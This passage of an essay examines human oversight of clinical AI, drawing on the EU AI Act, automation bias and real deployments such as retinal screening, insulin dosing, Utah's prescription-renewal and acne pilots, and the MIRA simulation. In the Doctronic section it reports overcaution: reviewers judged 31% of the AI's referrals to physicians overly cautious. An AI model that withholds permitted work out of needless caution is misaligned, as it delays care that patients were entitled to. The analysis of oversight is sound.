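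Three articles of the Act matter most for the division of work between clinicians and AI. Article 13 requires developers ("providers" in the Act) to make a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, and foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Intensive care nurses change syringes often, so the dosing program's developer would have trouble arguing that an interrupted infusion was unforeseeable.

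Under Article 14, developers must design systems that people can oversee effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

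Awareness of automation bias probably isn't enough to prevent it. In the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, even physicians trained to judge AI output critically scored lower when given flawed advice.

Pressing a stop button usually makes a factory robot safe, but stopping a medical device can harm the patient. Stopping a norepinephrine pump, for example, can make a patient's blood pressure collapse. A safe state for an automatic vasopressor controller might therefore be to continue the last dose and call a nurse.

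Article 26 requires hospitals, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The unit's original rule would be hard to defend under this article, because the resident stood beside the pump but only the consultant at home could approve the dose. Letting the resident decide solves the authority problem, but a junior doctor who has two minutes and cannot see the reasons for the program's output may still lack the necessary support.

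### The delay and the argument about double regulation

These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. On 7 May 2026 EU negotiators agreed on a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them to 2 August 2028. Standards, guidance and the bodies that assess products weren't ready, according to Taylor Wessing.

The device industry wanted more than a delay. The trade association MedTech Europe argues in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that existing device law already sets rigorous safety and performance requirements. It says applying the AI Act as well adds complexity and paperwork and could slow patients' access to new technology, without making products safer.

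The European Parliament largely agreed. It proposed moving medical devices to a different section of the Act's annex, so that developers would meet the AI requirements through device law alone. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both sets of rules, and it prevailed. As a compromise, the European Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. Until it does, developers must satisfy both sets of rules.

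The industry has a point about duplication, since a second set of technical documents for the same product doesn't protect anyone. However, device law mainly covers manufacturers, while Article 26 concerns who oversees the AI in a hospital and whether they have the authority to act. Under the Parliament's plan, hospitals would probably have had that duty only if lawmakers added a similar one to device law. A single procedure for developers would be easier to justify if hospitals kept their duties.

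The rules could change again before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising device law to make it the main framework for medical AI and limit the AI Act's role. MedTech Europe is now focusing its lobbying on that revision.

### Would these rules produce effective oversight?

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to test such rules. It assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argues that a person can reduce risk effectively only if they meet four conditions. The paper compares these conditions with the AI Act, and the table adds the American rules and the resident.

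| Condition | What it means | Rules that address it | The resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Being able to change the system or its effects | Articles 14 and 26 | Can reject the dose |
| Epistemic access | Knowing enough about the risk and how to reduce it | FDA's fourth criterion; Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Doesn't know about the syringe |
| Self-control | Being able to pay attention, choose an action and carry it out | Article 14, in part | Is working at two in the morning |
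| Fitting intentions | Wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests proper weight | Very little | Wants to help, but may fear blame for overruling the AI |

In their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. A hospital that doesn't give the resident enough information therefore weakens both its safeguard and its case for blaming the resident.

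The rules do best on causal power, because a legislator can require an override or a stop button. They also cover information extensively, but mostly information about the AI. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14's list includes understanding the system's output but doesn't mention its input. Article 13 partly fills this gap by requiring the instructions to specify the input data where appropriate. The FDA's advice to show missing or unexpected data for each patient is closer to what the resident needed, but it is part of an exemption that the dosing program can't use.

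Time affects several of the conditions. Sterz and colleagues note that a few seconds may be too little time to understand a warning or, in extreme cases, even to press the button. None of the five items in Article 14's list mentions time. A court might interpret the "support" that hospitals owe under Article 26 to include time, but the Act doesn't specify how much is enough. The FDA considers time pressure, but only to decide which products to regulate.

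The rules barely address intentions. Sterz and colleagues think the AI Act's large penalties encourage compliance, but they warn that role conflicts can arise when the person overseeing an AI also uses it to make decisions. Almost every clinician with decision support does both. A resident, for example, has to check the program while treating the patient quickly and getting to the next bed. A duty to explain every override could make this conflict worse, because a clinician who suspects an error but can't justify the suspicion may prefer to accept the advice. Penda's ranking of clinicians by unresolved red alerts may have created similar pressure.

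The framework requires "sufficient" knowledge without specifying how much that is, a weakness it partly acknowledges. It presents this as useful flexibility, since a factory and a hospital need different things, but it gives an inspector little to measure. The AI Act has the same problem. Its technical standards may eventually help, but courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight.

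One solution is to ask for evidence that the oversight works. Sterz and colleagues cite a review of 41 policy documents by Ben Green, who wants institutions to show that people can oversee an AI before relying on their oversight. None of the rules described here clearly requires this. Simulated cases with planted errors could provide this evidence, if the hospital ran them with its usual staffing and time limits. Residents who approve nearly all the planted wrong doses don't have sufficient knowledge, even if the instructions are complete.

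## Should a clinician always have the final say?

Many hospitals require a clinician to approve an AI's recommendation before anything happens to the patient. If they applied this rule to every task, clinicians would have a universal veto. The case against one has four steps:

1. On some tasks, the AI is right more often than clinicians.
2. When clinicians overrule the AI on those tasks, they replace more right answers than wrong ones.
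3. Waiting for a clinician delays care, and delay harms some patients.
4. On those tasks, a universal veto therefore costs lives.

An AI's greater accuracy isn't enough to show that clinicians shouldn't have the final say. As the veto formula showed, a clinician who is wrong more often than the AI can still improve on its decisions by overruling it in the right cases. Requiring a clinician to approve every decision causes delay, but letting one stop the AI at any time, without prior approval of each decision, usually doesn't. Evidence about delay is therefore a reason to avoid compulsory approval, but not a reason to remove the clinician's power to intervene.

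There is reasonable evidence that AI can be more accurate than clinicians at reading some images and at diagnosing from written records. The evidence about clinicians overruling AI comes mostly from experiments on written cases, where clinicians working with a strong AI often scored below the AI alone. The claim about lives is an extrapolation, because none of the trials described so far compared patients treated by an AI alone with patients treated by the same AI under a clinician's veto.

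Clinicians have already given up the final say on some tasks. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, gives the example of blood counts. As a student he counted cells under a microscope, which took at least half an hour per patient and often produced errors. A machine now does this more accurately, and he is glad to be rid of the work. But a blood count is a measurement, and a doctor still decides how to act on the result.

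### Retinal screening in primary care

In 2018, IDx-DR, a program that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina long before the patient notices anything, and early treatment can prevent blindness.

Clinic staff photograph both eyes. The program then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to read, staff retake them and refer the patient if that fails. Patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, or with advanced disease already diagnosed by a doctor, should go straight to a specialist. The program doesn't look for other eye diseases.

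Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and his colleagues tested the program on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites and could analyse results for 819. Compared with an expert reading centre's judgment of more detailed images, the program detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both results beat the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance. The trial measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how much sight the program saved, or whether a doctor looking at the same photographs would have done worse.

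The better argument for autonomous screening is that it can reduce delay. Risa Wolf and colleagues at Johns Hopkins randomised 164 young people with diabetes to autonomous AI screening at their clinic or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had had an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw a specialist.

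Suppose 100 patients have retinopathy that needs attention. If 22% attend after a referral, specialists see 22. If the program screens all 100, it detects 87 and misses 13, and about 56 of those detected reach a specialist. This estimate combines results from adults and young people, so it is only rough. The comparison also isn't a fair test of the veto, because a human grader could read the same photographs remotely, as graders do in England's screening programme, and the patient would still need only one visit. Much of the benefit comes from putting a camera in the clinic. Autonomy adds an immediate result and removes the need for graders, which matters most where there are few of them.

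Use of AI retinal screening grew slowly at first. Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford found about 15,000 US insurance claims for it from 2018 to mid-2023, although more than 30 million Americans have diabetes.

### Insulin within a clinician's limits

UpDoc adjusts insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes between appointments. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets, the rule for changing the dose, and the instructions for high or low blood sugar that is not yet an emergency. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software applies the clinician's rule and tells the patient what to take. It can also withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help, according to the Hindustan Times.

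HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports that the company calls UpDoc the first FDA-cleared platform of its kind to use language models that talk to patients. But the dosing logic is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose, and the language model seems to handle only the conversation. Because the clinician has made most of the decision in advance, UpDoc is a weaker precedent for AI autonomy than it sounds. The conversation can still cause harm. If a patient reports a blood sugar of 62, which is too low, and the software records 162, even a perfectly reliable rule will give the wrong dose.

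The FDA's summary for UpDoc lists no clinical study. The agency cleared the software because it was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin program, and because the company supplied software documentation and tests showing that patients and clinicians could use UpDoc safely. That may be enough for software that follows a doctor's rule, but it isn't evidence that patients do better without a doctor approving each change.

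### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further by waiving some of its own laws. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions written by a clinician. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company if it keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

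The AI checks the patient's identity and prescription history, asks about side effects and changes in health, and can recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from starting a drug, changing a treatment plan or renewing controlled substances. The list of about 190 eligible drugs excludes injectables but includes psychiatric medicines. The AI must pass uncertain cases to a physician.

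In Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, physicians were originally supposed to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the AI would act alone in that class, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But in October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). So the best-known experiment in autonomous prescribing has mostly tested an AI that drafts renewals for a doctor to approve.

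Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time.

The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The second physician reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, and so could overturn an objection but not object to a renewal the first had accepted. Both physicians also relied on information the AI had gathered, so neither would have known if it had failed to ask about a new symptom. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That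 is a sensible benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the AI or the reviewers were right.

The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. This would save time but increase the risk of approving a case that a physician should have seen, and the reviewers' opinions don't show how many patients the extra caution protected.

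The evidence that delay harms these patients is also limited. Matt Pavelle, the other founder, said that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulties in getting a prescription. But he counted not being able to afford the drug as one of those difficulties, and faster renewals wouldn't solve that. About three months into the pilot, Utah's AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefits.

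A newer Utah pilot is closer to real autonomy. Since October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has photographed adults' faces, graded their acne and chosen among eight creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, a physician checks each prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. The AI then prescribes for another 400 people by itself, and a physician reviews those prescriptions weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions monthly, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Every prescription carries a clinician's name although no clinician writes it, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of holding people responsible for what they control.

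### MIRA and its simulated emergency department

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system on much broader tasks than those involving retinal photographs or acne creams. The system, MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), worked through emergency cases in a simulated electronic record. It questioned a patient played by a second AI, ordered tests, made a diagnosis, prescribed drugs and booked operations.

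The cases came from real patients at a Boston hospital who each had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lungs. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly. Four board-certified physicians using the same simulation got 78.1% right, and a group of six made up mostly of residents got 71.1%. MIRA also followed treatment guidelines more closely.

This supports the claim that AI can be more accurate, with several reservations. Ferber and colleagues excluded records that lacked essential information, such as a chest image for suspected pneumonia, and patients whom the hospital had admitted under a completely different diagnosis. These exclusions are reasonable for building a test, but they remove many of the cases in which an emergency doctor most needs help. The simulated patient answered from a tidy written history, while real patients forget things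 and contradict themselves. Nobody could examine the patient or notice that they looked sicker than their test results suggested.

The simulation may also have handicapped the physicians. It had no ready-made panels of blood tests, so users had to pick each test from a long list. The board-certified physicians requested 28% of the blood tests in the original records and MIRA requested 51%. A doctor who normally orders a whole panel at once might have done better with familiar software.

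MIRA's safety results are good but limited. A physician who checked its work on 56 patients found no serious drug interactions or allergy errors, but with so few patients, the true rate could still be about 5%. Of 468 prescriptions, 15 gave the wrong route, such as into a vein instead of by mouth. In a separate test with 80 constructed cases, a modified version admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed and nine of the 42 who didn't.

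No physician could overrule MIRA during the simulation, so the study can't show whether a veto would have made its answers better or worse. Because MIRA was 87.8% accurate, a reviewer would have to reject its wrong diagnoses at more than seven times the rate of its right ones to improve the results. Some doctors might manage that, particularly at the bedside. Ferber and colleagues don't want MIRA to replace clinicians, and they expect hospitals to begin with narrower tasks under physician review. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, who commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), stressed that MIRA is a research development and not a system in use in hospitals. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA ran on base models that were outdated by the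 time of publication. Newer models will probably make it more accurate, but they won't supply what the simulation left out.

### Missing facts and patients' values

The most common defence of the veto is that clinicians know things the record doesn't contain. David Liebovitz of Northwestern University told TechTarget that AI still can't assess cues such as tone of voice and body language. But this argument supports a veto only for someone who has that extra knowledge, and in the septic patient's case that was the nurse, not the consultant who approved the dose.

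Missing information is much less of a problem in retinal screening, because the photograph contains nearly everything the program needs. The main exception is symptoms. A patient who has started seeing dark spots needs a specialist whatever the program finds, so someone has to ask about symptoms. A receptionist could do that with a short checklist, and no clinician would have to approve the result.

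Prescription renewals fall somewhere in between. A hospital may have found a kidney problem last week that the patient doesn't mention. In May 2026, a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from Utah's AI office considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. It compared the information available to the AI with what clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions. That is the right comparison, because a doctor who renews a prescription without opening the record does not protect against a missing fact. The state's slides for the licensing board later listed improved health record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

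Another defence is that medical choices often depend on what the patient values, as with whether the 78-year-old should stay in intensive care. Once she or her family has chosen full treatment, though, the next norepinephrine dose is almost entirely a technical matter. In retinal screening, a patient may refuse the photograph or later laser treatment, but their values don't affect whether the retina is damaged. This defence therefore fully covers decisions that depend on the patient's values, but not technical judgements like these.

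### One error, thousands of patients

A bad assumption in a program can harm patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients. Suppose a dosing program handles 5,000 sudden falls in blood pressure a year across 50 hospitals, and 2% of them come from an unrecorded syringe change. The program will recommend about 100 unnecessary dose increases a year, all for the same reason. Staff at each hospital will see about two on average, and may attribute both to chance.

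Case-by-case approval is a poor defence against this kind of error, because each clinician sees only a few cases and the recommendation looks normal in all of them. Someone who could see all 100 would have a much better chance of spotting the pattern, and the developer could then fix the error everywhere. The risk of a shared error is therefore a stronger argument for central monitoring than for a universal veto. Even so, a nurse who can stop the pump still protects their own patient until someone finds the fault.

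Retinal screening shows how much monitoring this can take. Suppose 10% of patients have retinopathy, and a new camera reduces the program's detection rate from 87% to 77%. The share of cleared patients who have retinopathy then rises from about 1.6% to 2.7%. If an expert rereads 100 negative results, the expected number of missed cases rises from about 1.6 to 2.7, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If the expert rereads 2,000, it rises from about 31 to 55, which is a clear warning. Without such checks, the clinic might learn of the problem only when patients start losing their sight.

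### What patients and medical bodies want

Patients generally want a clinician in charge. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 21 members of patient and family advisory councils in one American hospital network, and interviews with 20 of them. Respondents gave an average score of 1.38 out of 5 when asked whether AI should have sole responsibility for decisions about a patient's treatment plan. Interviewees expected the clinician to interpret the AI's output and make the final decision.

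The sample was small and narrow. All but one participant was white, and 81% had a university degree. The question was also about whole treatment plans, so someone who strongly disagreed might still accept an automatic eye test. Participants were neutral on whether patients should be able to opt out of AI (average 3.33), but agreed that all patients should know how it is used in their care (4.48).

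Being able to reach a clinician is also different from having one approve every decision. Participants in the Geneva workshops gave top priority to being able to request human review. A retinal clinic can offer this cheaply by letting any patient ask for a specialist's opinion. The septic patient is probably sedated and unable to ask, so her protection has to come from a nurse who is free to stop the pump and a family who know whom to call.

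Medical bodies also defend the clinician's role, but they don't all ask for the same thing. The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted the term "augmented intelligence" in a 2019 statement to stress that AI should support physicians' judgment, not replace it. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI shouldn't practise medicine on its own. If it does, he thinks it should meet the same high standards as humans, and he doubts that it can. His doubt is partly empirical, so trials could prove it wrong for a particular task.

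The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), whose members work on health data and software, sets out a more detailed position in its diagram *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*. The diagram distinguishes three arrangements: a human approves each action, a human supervises and steps in when needed, or the AI acts without human review. AMIA wants people to remain responsible, but warns that 'a human "check" is not enough' and calls for continuous monitoring of whether a system still merits trust. This position fits the evidence on vetoes better than simply requiring sign-off. However, the diagram doesn't assign particular tasks to the three arrangements, which is harder than distinguishing them.

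In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned of only after the system went live. The state refused but set up a joint working group. Nolla met with the board before its own pilot began, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

### Authority for one task at a time

A regulator or hospital can grant an AI authority over one task, based on evidence about that task, and withdraw the authority if results worsen. This is a middle course between letting clinicians veto every AI decision and giving AI general autonomy. Rajiva Gupta, the physician who wrote the Hindustan Times article, calls it graded autonomy. He wants India to automate low-risk administration first and extend AI to clinical tasks only after testing and auditing it on Indian patients.

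Utah's AI office has asked the licensing board to help it evaluate several ways of overseeing clinical AI. One resembles a medical career, in which the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing authorities would then oversee it as they do doctors. Another would require evidence from structured, monitored trials. A third would track the system throughout its life for bad outcomes, bias and declining accuracy. These approaches could work together, and probably should. A residency can show how an AI handles ordinary patients, but without a comparison group it can't show whether they would have done better with a doctor.

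The evidence should also match the task. Before the Utah pilot, Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That is a different task from deciding whether a person with a chronic illness can safely stay on a drug. The most useful trial would compare usual care, the AI with a clinician's approval, and the AI alone with a clinician on call. It would measure patients' outcomes, including those of patients who went without care while waiting.

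The number of cases reviewed also matters. If reviewers find no serious mistakes in the first 250 renewals of a class of drugs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For Nolla's first 100 patients, the upper limit is about 3%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. For a heart drug that 100,000 people take, 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious mistakes. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a serious mistake, and reviewers who can recognise such mistakes.

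By these standards, limited autonomy is justified for retinal screening. The program answers a narrow question and follows a clear rule for handing cases to a clinician. Its accuracy has been tested in a prospective trial, and there is evidence that more patients get examined when it is used. Clinics should still reread a sample of negative results. The septic patient's dosing program has had no such trial, so a unit would have to test even small, reversible steps before letting the program take them on its own.

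Withdrawing authority from an AI system is only possible if someone can take the task back. An intensive care unit can return to manual dosing within minutes, provided its staff have kept up the skill. A primary care clinic that switches off its retinal program may have nobody who can read the photographs. It would have to refer patients to specialists again, and many patients wouldn't go. Before the program starts, the clinic should decide how many missed cases would trigger a switch to a remote grader and arrange for one to take over.
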